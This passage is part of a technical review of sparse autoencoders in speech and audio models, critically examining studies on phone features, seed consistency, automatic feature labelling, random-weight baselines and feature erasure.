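| Voicing | (1, 0, 0) | 2.10 |
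| Closed lips | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.34 |
| Loudness | (0, 1, 0) | 0.90 |
| Nasality | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0.46 |

If the SAE can keep two features, it keeps voicing and closed lips. The reconstruction is $2.1 \times (1, 0, 0) + 1.34 \times (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.1,\ 0.804,\ 1.072)$, and the loss is about 0.014. With a real SAE, somebody has to work out the names in the first column from the inputs that activate each feature.

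Early SAEs enforced sparsity with a penalty $\lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$, which grows in proportion to the total activation. TopK SAEs keep the $k$ highest scores in each frame. BatchTopK, which Aparin and colleagues chose after trying three variants, applies the limit to a whole batch. With $n$ frames and $m$ features, it keeps the $nk$ highest of all $nm$ scores, so $k$ is the average number kept per frame. Suppose the batch also contains a frame from a pause, with scores of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The four highest scores across both frames are 2.1, 1.34, 0.9 and 0.5, so the [b] frame keeps three features and the pause keeps one.

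That seems sensible for speech, where some frames contain much more than others. It also means a weak feature can count as active or inactive depending on the rest of the batch. When Aparin and colleagues measured how stable their features are, they applied the rule to one recording at a time, so a long pause leaves more features for the frames that contain more.

### What SAEs found elsewhere, and their known faults

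Early SAEs trained directly on images learned features such as edges, according to the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025). For language models, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that SAE features were easier to interpret than directions found by comparable methods. Later SAEs separated signs of gender from professional content in career biographies and let researchers remove chosen concepts from image generators without retraining them.

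SAEs also preserve most of the information a text model uses. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) replaced activations in the language model Qwen3-8B with reconstructions from a dictionary of 65,536 features. The reconstructions scored about 0.985 on a scale where 1 means the model's output doesn't change. But the three kinds of SAE compared in the study used their features differently even though they reconstructed the activations equally well, so good reconstruction doesn't settle which dictionary is right.

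Three faults follow from this freedom. One is feature splitting, where a single feature breaks into several narrower ones. For example, a [b] feature might split into [b] before front vowels and [b] before back vowels. Another is absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues studied in text models. For example, a voicing feature might be active for [d], [g] and [z] but not for [b], because the dictionary also has a [b] feature whose direction already includes voicing. Training limits how many features can be active at once, so it favors using one feature for [b] instead of two. Anyone who reads the voicing feature as "this sound is voiced" will be wrong about every [b]. The third fault is that an SAE starts from random weights, so a different seed can lead to a different dictionary.

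SAEs may also not be worth the effort. Aparin and colleagues cite Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that SAE features had no advantage over ordinary linear probes on several text classification tasks.

### What AudioSAE found

Aparin and colleagues trained SAEs on every encoder layer of HuBERT-base and Whisper-small. Both encoders have 12 layers and represent each frame with 768 numbers. Each SAE has 6,144 features, eight times that number, and on average 50 are active per frame. An SAE with four times as many features reconstructed the activations about equally well. They trained each SAE on just under 2,800 hours of audio, about 40% of it speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds. HuBERT was trained only on audiobooks, so more than half of the audio used to train its SAEs was of a kind absent from its own training data.

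Several features match events a listener would recognise. One in layer 4 of HuBERT responds to whispering, with an F1 score of 0.6 (F1 combines missed and false detections, and 1 is perfect). Both models have features for laughter, sighs and sneezes. No single feature reliably detected breathing or animal sounds in general, although automatic captioning of the clips that activated features most strongly revealed some for birdsong, alarms and guitars. The F1 scores are somewhat inflated because the search tried every feature that was active on the target sound at many thresholds and accepted any that scored above 0.5.

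Two features in layer 11 of HuBERT mark where speech begins and ends. The researchers found them by averaging one-second spectrograms centred on the frames that activated each feature. The energy lay to the right of the centre for one feature, meaning that speech followed the activation, and to the left for the other, meaning that speech came before it. This method needs no labels or captions, and it works because speech boundaries look alike whatever the words are.

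The study also counts how many features specialise in speech, music or other sounds. In layer 7 of Whisper, speech features make up only about 3.5% of the total when counted by frame, but this count measures broad responses to speech and leaves out most of the phone features one would hope to find. A feature counts only if it is active in at least 4 percentage points more of the frames in one domain than in either of the others. Even a perfect [b] detector would not qualify, because [b] takes up far less than 4% of speech.

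Aparin and colleagues also compared 1,000 features from each model with brain recordings of 19 people listening to an audiobook. About 1.5% of the HuBERT features and 1% of the Whisper features correlated with the signal from one electrode, and many of these respond to particular vowels. They interpret these correlations as alignment with human neural processing, but such a small share of features is weak evidence for that. Vowels are the loudest parts of speech, so loudness alone might produce such a correlation.

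### How strict was the phone test?

The best evidence for phone features is a labelling test on the last layer of each model. Aparin and colleagues aligned 1,000 recordings with their transcripts and labelled a feature with a phoneme if it was present in more than half of the frames where the feature was active. On a test set of 1,000 recordings, they counted a frame as correct if at least one of its active features had the right label. Whisper scored 0.92 and HuBERT 0.89.

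This rule never penalises a wrong label. If the features active during the [b] of "bad" have the labels [b], [p], [d] and [m], the frame is correct. To see how much that helps, suppose that each of 50 active features had a label chosen at random from 39 phonemes. At least one would be right with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{38}{39}\right)^{50} \approx 0.73.$$

The true chance level is probably different, because many features won't have a label and the remaining labels aren't random, but a score of 0.92 under this rule is still much less impressive than 92% accuracy from a classifier that has to name one phoneme. Using the label of the most active labelled feature would be a fairer test. The study also doesn't include the same test on the models' ordinary neurons, so it can't show how much the SAE adds.

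A smaller experiment does compare SAE features with HuBERT's original dimensions. In recordings of five speakers saying the letters of the alphabet, one or two well-chosen SAE features were enough to tell a vowel from the others, and so were one or two of HuBERT's 768 original dimensions. At least for isolated vowels, then, HuBERT already had usable detectors without an SAE. This fits the Whisper results, where listening to clips produced single-phone labels for many neurons.

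*Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Parra, 2025) gives a more mixed picture of HuBERT's phone features. Parra used an SAE with an L1 penalty to split the last layer of a HuBERT-large model, further trained to transcribe speech, into 4,096 features, using only about four hours of read English. Of the ten features whose activation varied most, four responded most to affricates (sounds like the "ch" in "chip"), and three responded to every class of sound. Parra calls those three polysemantic, but they might track something simple that all the classes share, such as loudness. Ten features are also a small sample of 4,096.

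### Do two training runs find the same features?

AudioSAE's abstract says that over 50% of features stay consistent across random seeds. To measure this, Aparin and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same activations and compared when their features were active. For features $a$ and $b$, the overlap is

$$\chi(a, b) = \frac{\text{frames where both are active}}{\text{frames where at least one is active}}.$$

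A feature counts as recurring if some feature in the other SAE overlaps with it by more than 0.5. These are the numbers of recurring features, out of 6,144, on LibriSpeech audiobooks:

| Comparison | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, two random seeds | 419 | 1,768 | 2,930 | 4,295 | 3,164 |
| HuBERT, one run at halfway and at the end | 1,532 | 2,495 | 3,637 | 5,049 | 4,340 |
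| HuBERT and Whisper | 50 | 95 | 65 | 125 | 180 |

Agreement between seeds exceeds 50% only in layer 10 (70%) and layer 12 (51%), and is 7% in layer 1. On environmental sounds, it stays below 50% in all five layers. The study doesn't report a second seed for Whisper, so the results support the abstract's claim only for the late layers of one model, on speech and, in layer 10, also on music.

The layer 1 figure probably exaggerates the disagreement, though. Only a quarter of the features there match even between the halfway point and the end of the same run, so the dictionary was still changing a great deal during the second half of training. Some of the 6,144 features are never active, so they can't match anything. The overlap measure also heavily penalizes small differences in timing. If one [b] feature is active in frames 1 to 5 and another in frames 3 to 7, they share three frames out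 of seven, which is below the threshold even though both detect [b]. This problem doesn't arise in text when the feature detects a single token.

For comparison, Aparin and colleagues analysed Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the text model Gemma 2, with 16,384 features each. They counted the features that have a near-duplicate in the same SAE. In Gemma Scope, the number ranges from 2,734 (17%) in layer 24 to 7,825 (48%) in layer 6. The share never exceeds 6% in HuBERT, while in Whisper it reaches 13% on the audiobooks and 22% on music. They also measured how many features recur from one examined layer to the next. About 18 to 21% do in Gemma. On the audiobooks, the range is 1 to 24% for HuBERT and 10 to 44% for Whisper, with the highest values in the late layers of both speech models.

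This doesn't show that speech SAEs are less redundant than text SAEs. The Gemma dictionaries are more than twice as large, and a larger dictionary has more room for near-copies. Two rare features can also count as duplicates if they happen to be active on the same few tokens of the test text. The examined layers are four to six apart in Gemma and two or three apart in the speech models. Most importantly, the comparison doesn't include two Gemma SAEs with different seeds, so we can't tell from it whether seed dependence is worse in speech or in text.

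HuBERT and Whisper have equally wide layers and receive the same recordings, yet at most 180 of their features match, about 3% (bottom row of the table). Two HuBERT dictionaries for the same layer share 3,164. Feature splitting could explain why so few features match across the models even though both do so well on the phone test. Suppose Whisper has a single feature for [b], while HuBERT has three, each active for a third of all [b]s. Each HuBERT feature then overlaps with Whisper's by only about a third, so none counts as a match even though both models represent [b]. Merging the features that share a phoneme label and comparing the merged groups would test this explanation. Until someone does this, the evidence supports similar kinds of features in the two models but very few identical ones.

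### Text and speech in the same dictionary

HuBERT and Gemma differ in architecture, training and SAE dictionary as well as modality. Comparing text and speech within the text-to-speech model CosyVoice3 avoids many of these other differences, because both kinds of token pass through the same layers. Koriagin and colleagues trained one BatchTopK SAE per layer on both kinds of token, each with 16,384 features and an average of 50 active per token.

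Koriagin and colleagues measured explained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. In layer 4 it was slightly higher for speech (0.992) than for text (0.986), but by layer 20 it was 0.08 lower for speech. So speech isn't inherently harder to split into a few features. The gap appears in the layers where the model predicts the next speech token. They suggest this is because the speech vocabulary is larger and less predictable. Another reason may be that the model generates only speech, so its late layers have more to compute at speech positions than at text positions.

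The features range from one for the word "British" in a description of the speaker's accent to one for the sound of laughter. Some respond to both text and speech. The most literal example is a feature for the sound "ohl", which is active both when the text spells the sound and when the model speaks it. These mixed features make up 47% of the dictionary in layer 12 but only 4% in layer 20, where 74% of features are active mainly on speech. These percentages are based on each feature's 20 strongest activations, so they may miss weaker responses to the other modality.

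### Are SAE features better than simpler directions?

In *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models*, Diwan, Harwath and Choi (2026) compared SAE features with PCA directions and random directions, a comparison that AudioSAE lacks. They studied six text-to-speech models that imitate a voice from a few seconds of audio. They used probes to predict 55 properties that software can measure, such as pitch and loudness, and 21 that people had labelled, such as whispering and accent.

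When the probes could use every feature, PCA and even random directions beat the SAE on the measured properties. When they could use only two features, the SAE beat PCA on the labelled properties in all six models, but on the measured properties in only one. The two-feature test is more relevant because an SAE is supposed to concentrate a concept in a few features, and the SAE does have an advantage there, but only for certain concepts. The comparison isn't quite even, since each SAE feature is represented by its maximum over the recording, which suits a brief sound such as a laugh, while each PCA or random direction is represented by its average, which suits a property such as overall loudness.

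Mariotte, Lebourdais and colleagues (2025) found something similar with recordings of 20 professional singers in *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models More Explainable*. SAE features from HuBERT, WavLM and two other audio models predicted properties of the voice about as well as the original activations did, while using fewer dimensions. The researchers acknowledge that sparsity itself partly explains this reduction, because a sparser code that keeps the same information must hold it in fewer dimensions. A comparison with a random-weight SAE would have shown how much of the reduction comes from training.

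*From Black Box to Biomarker* (2025) found that some SAE features in a speech-based Parkinson's disease detector correlate with hand-designed acoustic measurements.

A model's task seems to influence which features appear. Diwan and colleagues examined 500 SAE features in a voice-cloning model. Of these, 92 had descriptions that passed automatic checks, and 72 of those picked out groups of similar voices, such as male audiobook narrators. A model needs fine distinctions between voices to clone them, but Whisper can transcribe speech without them. However, Diwan and colleagues point out that voice quality may be easier for the automatic judge to detect and describe. They also compared whole recordings, which favours properties that last throughout a recording. Aparin and colleagues found phonemes when they looked for them frame by frame. Laughter is one of the few features found in all four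 of HuBERT, Whisper, CosyVoice3 and the voice-cloning model.

*Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, by Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, compared seven audio encoders. In CLAP, which learns to match sounds with written descriptions, the evidence for a label was concentrated in an average of about eight SAE features. In the speech encoders, it was spread over larger sets of more polysemantic features. CLAP's training probably explains the difference, since a label such as "dog bark" is close to the descriptions it learned to match. Modality can't explain it, because all seven encoders take in audio.

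### Audio codecs

Audio codecs, which compress sound into discrete codes and reconstruct it from them, are the clearest case so far of SAEs working poorly on audio. Aparin and colleagues trained an SAE on EnCodec but set it aside. It had about as many features that were ever active as EnCodec's activations had dimensions, while the SAEs for HuBERT and Whisper had at least twice as many active features as dimensions. An SAE with no more active features than dimensions has found little more than a new set of axes for the activations, and it provides no evidence of superposition.

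Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used accent as a test case in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*. They averaged each recording's activations over time, trained SAEs on the averages, and measured how much worse a classifier separated American from British speakers when it used the SAE features instead of the averages. At the sparsest setting, the classifier's F1 score fell by 16 to 20 points for EnCodec at 6 kilobits per second, and by less than 10 points for the codecs DAC, Mimi and SpeechTokenizer.

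The comparison is biased against EnCodec because Wang and colleagues set the number of active features in proportion to the number of dimensions in a codec's activations. This gives EnCodec 7 active features and DAC 52, so EnCodec's would be expected to preserve less. Among the versions of EnCodec, the one that compresses most, at 1.5 kilobits per second, lost only 7 to 10 points, which made it the easiest to split into sparse features. The number of dimensions can't explain this, because every version has 128. Wang and colleagues suggest the reason is that this version uses fewer codebooks, the lists from which a codec picks its codes.

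They also tested whether accent depends on which features are active or on how strongly they are active. Mimi and SpeechTokenizer were trained partly to imitate WavLM and HuBERT, and for them the list of active features alone preserved most of the accuracy. For DAC, which was trained only to reproduce sound, the activation strengths alone did better than the list, even when they were sorted so that none could be matched to its feature. Sorted strengths can't represent particular pronunciations, so DAC's result may reflect differences in recording quality. The speakers come from 11 datasets, and American and British speakers may be unevenly spread across them.

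A follow-up with the same main title by Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on single frames of five codecs. Editing the features most associated with gender, age or accent usually moved a classifier's output for the resulting speech in the intended direction, but it also tended to garble words, so the features weren't purely about the speaker. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) mapped SAE features from audio autoencoders to pitch, amplitude and timbre. SAEs can find usable features in networks that learn to reproduce sound, but these features correspond more to acoustic qualities than to units such as phones.

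### One frame at a time

Nearly all of these SAEs treat each frame as if it had no neighbours. Aparin and colleagues even shuffle the frames before training. In *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the researchers show what this amounts to mathematically. Minimising the usual SAE loss is the same as finding the most probable feature activations $z_1, \dots, z_T$ under the assumption that

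$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t),$$

which means that knowing the features at one moment says nothing about the next. Lubana and colleagues found this badly wrong even for text, where the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in a language model's activation. It is surely worse for speech. The [b] in "bad tip" lasts about five frames, and an SAE has to select its features from scratch in each one.

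Lubana and colleagues connect this to feature splitting. They prove that when activations vary smoothly in more ways than the SAE has active features, an SAE with low error must switch between sets of features even for some activations that are very close together. Speech changes smoothly as the tongue moves from one position to the next, so its features may split in this way. The circle that tracks how much of a word has passed might also split into separate features for the word's beginning, middle and end.

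However, the model combines information from many frames before the SAE receives them. The two HuBERT features for the beginning and end of speech come from an SAE that received only single frames. A frame-by-frame SAE can therefore detect long events if the model marks them in individual frames, but its training does not encourage it to keep one feature active for a whole [b] instead of switching between three.

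Researchers have proposed several remedies, all developed on text models. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a loss term that encourages some features to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, object that concept features often turn on and off at scattered positions in a text. This objection is weaker for speech, where a phone feature should stay active for several frames in a row.

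Lubana and colleagues instead split each activation into a part predictable from the past and a new part, and require only the new part to be sparse and independent over time. The new part should be small in the middle of a long vowel and large at the start of the next consonant. The method would need some adapting for HuBERT and Whisper's encoder, though, because their frames also contain information from the future.

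Der and colleagues average the activations over a whole turn in a conversation and train the SAE on the averages. Given the false statement that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, an ordinary SAE activated features for digits and numerical reasoning, while the SAE trained on averages also activated a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles. They chose this example by hand, but it matches the pattern in speech, where researchers report features for phones when they look at frames and for voices when they look at whole recordings.

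An SAE needs to be trained on averages to reconstruct them well. In Der and colleagues' tests, an SAE trained on single tokens had an error of 0.355 on averages, compared with 0.097 for one trained on averages. They also built a nested SAE in which half of the features must reconstruct the average and the full set must reconstruct each token. Its error was 0.116 for averages and 0.167 for tokens. For speech, the average could cover a phone or a word, and the full set would still describe each frame. Keeping both levels would be important because the burst of a [t] can be over within a single frame, and an average over the whole consonant would mostly describe the silence before the burst.

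## Can sparse features in speech be labelled and scored as reliably as in text?

The SAE for a single layer of CosyVoice3 has 16,384 features, far too many to interpret by listening to clips. Researchers who study text models had the same problem and used language models to label the features. Much of the evidence that SAE features in text models are interpretable comes from these automatic labels, so it matters whether the procedure works as well on sound.

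### From activations to a score

Automatic labelling starts by running a large collection of text or audio through the network and recording where each feature is most active. A language model receives some of these examples and writes a short label, such as "four-digit years". A scoring model then judges how well the label fits each of a set of new examples, only some of which activate the feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version for text. The labelling model receives up to 15 of the sequences that activate a feature most. The scoring model then judges 50 sequences that activate the feature at various strengths and 50 random ones that don't.

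A common score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. For $P$ positives with ratings $p_i$ and $N$ negatives with ratings $n_j$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{PN}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[p_i > n_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = n_j]\Big).$$

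Suppose a feature's label is "the sound [k]". Three clips that activate the feature get ratings of 9, 7 and 4 out of 10, and three clips that don't activate it get 6, 2 and 1. Pairing each activating clip with each non-activating clip gives nine pairs. The activating clip has the higher rating in eight of them, so the AUROC is 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A low AUROC can mean that the feature responds to unrelated things, that the label is wrong, or that the scoring model can't recognise the property in the examples. Researchers have to consider the last possibility for speech, but they can mostly ignore it for text, because language models recognise years and legal phrases very reliably.

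### One network, two kinds of token

CosyVoice3 processes text and speech in the same layers, so Koriagin and colleagues first sorted its SAE features by modality. They classed a feature as speech if at least 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on speech tokens, as text if at most four did, and as mixed otherwise.

Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote each label from the feature's five strongest examples, presented as marked text, one-second clips or, for mixed features, both. The test used the feature's lower-ranked examples as positives and examples from other features as negatives. Gemini also did the scoring, rating each item from 0 to 10.

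| Type of feature | AUROC in layer 20 | Range across the scored layers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.921 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Speech | 0.653 | 0.65–0.72 |
| Mixed | 0.558 | 0.53–0.69 |

The layer 20 averages cover all 668 mixed features in the comparison and equally large samples of text and speech features. Mixed features score lower than both. They should score between the two if the only difficulty were that part of the evidence is sound, so many of them probably have no single description. Koriagin and colleagues also found that mixed features often look polysemantic, although a few are clean, such as one for the word "middle" in both writing and speech.

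The speech features labelled [k] and "ing" reach a perfect AUROC of 1, while one labelled as laughter reaches only 0.75. These examples are hand-picked. Values such as 0.750 and 0.917 also suggest that each feature's test had only about a dozen items, so one misjudged clip can change a score a lot.

Text and speech share features from the start. In the embeddings that enter the first layer, 45% of features are speech features, 43% are mixed and 12% are text features. Mixed features still make up 41% in layer 14, so most of their decline happens between layers 14 and 20. In the last layer, 83% are text features, which is surprising because the model is about to output speech. Koriagin and colleagues suggest that the last layer returns to something like the text vocabulary. But they note that the sequences they recorded there were much shorter and consisted mainly of text tokens. If most of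 the speech tokens were missing, few features could have counted as speech features, whatever the layer represents.

Reconstruction quality might also affect the labels, since a feature that captures only part of a pattern is harder to describe. Overall explained variance is 0.97 to 0.99 in the early layers and falls to 0.82 in layer 20. But explained variance for speech is only 0.08 lower than for text in layer 20, 0.065 lower in layer 16 and 0.015 lower in the last layer. These differences are small compared with the gap between the speech and text labels, so reconstruction is unlikely to be the main cause of that gap.

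### What one second of speech contains

The one-second clips are a more likely cause. A speech token covers 40 milliseconds, and the prompt tells Gemini only that the relevant moment is near the middle of the clip. "Bad tip" has six phones in 0.6 seconds, or ten per second. If [k] makes up 3% of phones, the chance that a random clip contains one somewhere is

$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 0.26.$$

A scorer that recognises [k] perfectly but can't locate it within the clip would rate about a quarter of the negatives as highly as the positives, giving an AUROC of 0.87 even with a perfect feature and a perfect label. For the vowel at the start of "about", which makes up roughly a tenth of English phones, the same calculation gives 0.67. For voicing it gives about 0.5, because nearly every second of speech contains a voiced sound. This test is therefore worst at confirming broad phonological features,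 which are among the best-supported findings from probes.

A text example also contains many tokens, but the active one is marked. The listening study of Whisper's neurons marked the active moment by amplifying the audio around it, and doing the same might help Gemini.

### When the label misses the sound

Aparin and colleagues report that one of their SAE features responds to the sound "ba", but their automatic procedure labelled it "a man is speaking". The procedure takes the frames where a feature's activation exceeds 0.1, joins them and cuts the result into two-second pieces. A captioning model describes each piece, and GPT-4o mini combines the captions into one label.

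Aparin and colleagues blame the captioning model, which was trained mainly on music and environmental sounds. Joining the frames may have made the problem worse. If the feature is active for ten frames at a time, a two-second clip consists of ten fragments from different places, without the sounds that surrounded them, and even a phonetician might struggle to describe it.

The label "A man is speaking" is still true of the "ba" clips, though, and its score would depend on the negatives. It would separate "ba" almost perfectly from birdsong and guitars, but would do no better than chance against other clips of men speaking. Scores from two audio studies are therefore hard to compare unless the negatives are similar. Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge that their own negatives don't test whether a label can distinguish a feature from its closest neighbours.

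Automatic labels do much better on longer sounds. Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, trained SAEs on Qwen2-Audio with environmental sounds and emotional speech. They used a captioning model to describe four clips per feature and a language model to name what the captions had in common. Expert listeners rated the names of 50 randomly chosen concepts at 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for ordinary neurons named the same way.

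Part of this success comes from how they chose the clips. They rank clips for each feature by

$$r = \mu \cdot c,$$

where $\mu$ is the feature's average activation over the clip and $c$ is the share of tokens where it is active. Their reason is that a single audio token is often too short to contain a meaningful sound, whereas neighbouring pixels in an image usually belong to the same thing. Adding $c$ improved the match between the names and the categories in a collection of everyday sounds, raising F1 from 0.42 to 0.60.

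This ranking suits features for sustained sounds, such as rain or an angry voice. It would pick clips with many [b]s for a [b] feature, and their captions might have nothing else in common. Faisal and colleagues also kept only the 5,000 features whose top clips were most alike according to CLAP, so most features for brief sounds had probably been removed before the experts listened to anything. This selection favours the SAE in the comparison with neurons, because it removes the SAE features whose top clips were least alike but keeps all 4,096 neurons in the layer.

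### Unclear features or a poor listener?

Koriagin and colleagues point out another problem with their scores: the same model writes and tests the labels. If Gemini mislabels heavy breathing as laughter, it may repeat the error when testing and give the wrong label a good score. That would inflate the averages, so it can't explain why speech scores low.

They also have some evidence that doesn't depend on a listening model. They trained classifiers, each using one SAE feature, to separate neutral speech from laughter, from emotional speech and from accented speech. In layer 12, the average AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.93 for all three properties. In layer 20, where speech labels average 0.653, it was 0.70 for laughter, 0.89 for emotion and 0.79 for accent.

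This suggests that some features track audible properties quite well. However, the neutral clips came from one dataset and the laughing, emotional and accented clips from three others, so the classifiers might be detecting differences in recording conditions. The classifiers also used the most useful feature for each property, while the label scores average over hundreds of features.

Testing Gemini on invented features with known meanings could help show whether the speech features are unclear or Gemini is bad at interpreting audio. TIMIT has phone boundaries marked by hand, so one could define a "feature" that is active only on [k], for example, and another that is active only on nasals. These would go through the same procedure, using one-second clips. Since the invented features are perfectly coherent, any shortfall from 1 would come from the labelling. If their scores averaged around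 0.65, the real speech features could be as clear as the text features. An average of 0.9 would mean that most of the gap between speech and text comes from the features, at least for phones.

It would also help to change only the form of the evidence, giving Gemini a phonetic transcript of each clip with the active phone marked instead of the audio. If the scores for phone features then rose sharply, the problem would be in recognising the sound. Human listeners are a somewhat uncertain benchmark, because Wu and colleagues found that crowd workers struggled to describe what a group of sounds had in common.

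*Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* trains a linear classifier to predict measured acoustic properties from the SAE features of music and singing. The classifier's weights show how much each feature contributes. The paper uses this method instead of listening models, on the grounds that they can't yet describe audio features as robustly as language models describe text features. The classifier predicted pitch with 75 to 87% accuracy across 66 possible pitches, but timbre, measured as 20 levels of spectral brightness, with only 17 to 46% accuracy. Like any probe, it can only find properties that someone chose in advance.

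### Accurate transcoders without clear features

If labels are unreliable, one alternative is to judge sparse features by how accurately they reproduce what the network computes. Batra and colleagues tested this on seven audio encoders, using SAEs and transcoders. A transcoder is trained to predict the output $y$ of a part of the network from that part's input $x$. Like an SAE, it uses only a few active features, but it minimises $\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2$ instead of the SAE's $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, so its features describe a step in the computation.

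In text models, transcoders seem to produce more interpretable features than sparse autoencoders. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared the two, trained on the same model and data, and found the transcoder features significantly more interpretable.

Batra and colleagues trained transcoders to predict an audio encoder's next layer, and the best explained 99.8% of the variance ($R^2$ = 0.998). Yet they found no "class-monosemantic routing" in Whisper-small, presumably meaning that a feature for one class of sound in one layer feeds a feature for the same class in the next. Across the layer transitions they analysed, explained variance had a correlation of only 0.123 with monosemanticity. Squaring this correlation shows that explained variance accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in monosemanticity.

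These findings are compatible because neighbouring layers of a transformer tend to have similar outputs. Each layer adds an update to the vector it receives, so copying the input may predict much of the output. A transcoder could therefore have a high $R^2$ while missing much of what the layer does, so copying the input would be a useful baseline. The zero for Whisper-small may also depend on the choice of classes. If the classes were categories such as "dog bark" or "angry", a connection between two [b] features wouldn't count.

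Korznikov and colleagues found a similar separation in artificial data, where they knew the true features. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the 3,200 features, and almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

Batra and colleagues also found that when they corrupted the audio, Whisper-small's overall activations stayed similar in direction, but the sparse features that a classifier relied on stopped being active. A feature correctly labelled [k] in clean speech might therefore miss many [k]s on a noisy street, and a test that uses only clean clips wouldn't reveal this.

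### What would an untrained network score?

High label scores don't guarantee that a network has learned anything interesting. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia text models and on copies with random weights. In one version, the random weights had the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. The researchers labelled 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. But scores fell to near chance when they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared.

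A random network can do well because it still gives the same token the same starting vector each time. If an activation is a sparse sum of features, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is a sum of the same features in new directions. The nonlinear parts of the network complicate this, but an SAE can still find a feature that is active only on the token "tip", and such a feature is very easy to label.

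Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. Entropy increased with depth in trained models, while features in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Training therefore changed the features in a way that the label scores didn't reflect. The gap in label scores between trained and random networks was wider for smaller Pythia models. Earlier studies had also found clear differences between trained and random networks for one-layer text models and models of chess.

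These results make the 0.921 score for text in CosyVoice3 less impressive. Koriagin and colleagues report that most of CosyVoice3's text features are active on individual tokens, words or punctuation marks, or in short contexts. One is active on the "ang" in "angry". A random network could produce many features like these. Text may therefore score higher partly because it already has a vocabulary, regardless of what the network has learned about it.

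Korznikov and colleagues instead randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, they kept every decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, and the labels still scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. But this restriction leaves room for learning, because a direction can still have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a feature perpendicular to its starting point, and the encoder, which determines when each SAE feature is active, could learn freely. When they fixed the encoder's directions at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. So learning matters for labels, at least in the encoder.

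They also tried random SAEs on CLIP's image network and compared by eye the photographs that activated each feature at four levels of strength. Some features from trained SAEs were clearer, but many weren't, and the researchers describe the difference as "not always sharp". The image network itself was trained, so this isn't the visual equivalent of Heap and colleagues' experiment.

For speech, the closest equivalent is the probing study by Martin and colleagues, in which HuBERT with random weights scored above chance. An SAE trained on a random HuBERT would probably find features for loudness or silence. It might find fewer easily labelled features than in text, because speech has no fixed vocabulary for random layers to preserve, and two [k]s never have exactly the same waveform.

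CosyVoice3 would make a better test, since both its text and its speech come as tokens from fixed lists. Repeating Koriagin and colleagues' procedure with the model's weights randomised would give each modality its own baseline. If text features from the randomised model scored 0.9 and speech features scored 0.5, the original 0.653 for speech would be better evidence of learning than the original 0.921 for text.

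## Can features in speech models be removed or steered as in text models?

A label such as "the sound [k]" can describe a feature accurately even if the network never uses that feature. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers change the feature and observe what happens. Erasure sets features to zero until a classifier can no longer recover some property, such as a speaker's accent. Steering raises or lowers features while the network runs to change its output.

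### Erasing a vowel and an accent

Aparin and colleagues tested erasure on their alphabet recordings from five speakers. They ranked HuBERT's 6,144 SAE features by how well each one separates "A" from the other vowels, removed them in that order, and trained a new classifier on the remaining features after each removal. Removing 1,152 features (19%) almost entirely erased "A". The classifiers still recognised the other vowels well until over 27% of the features (about 1,660) were gone. In a task with five accents of English, erasing accent required removing about 2,000 features.

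These numbers are surprisingly high, given that one or two features are enough to recognise a vowel in the same recordings. The other features must contain a lot of redundant information. In text models, by contrast, Aparin and colleagues write that removing tens of features is enough to erase gender or occupation. They conclude that speech concepts are more redundant and "inherently distributed".

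However, the count depends heavily on the classifier. The 1,152 figure comes from logistic regression without regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. With the standard penalty, removing only 160 to 400 features was enough. Aparin and colleagues prefer the unpenalised version because a penalised classifier might miss remaining information. But they had more features than training recordings, and they acknowledge that the unpenalised classifiers were numerically unstable. Such a classifier can combine many weak cues, some of which may be specific to how these speakers say "A", since the same five speakers appear in the training and test data.

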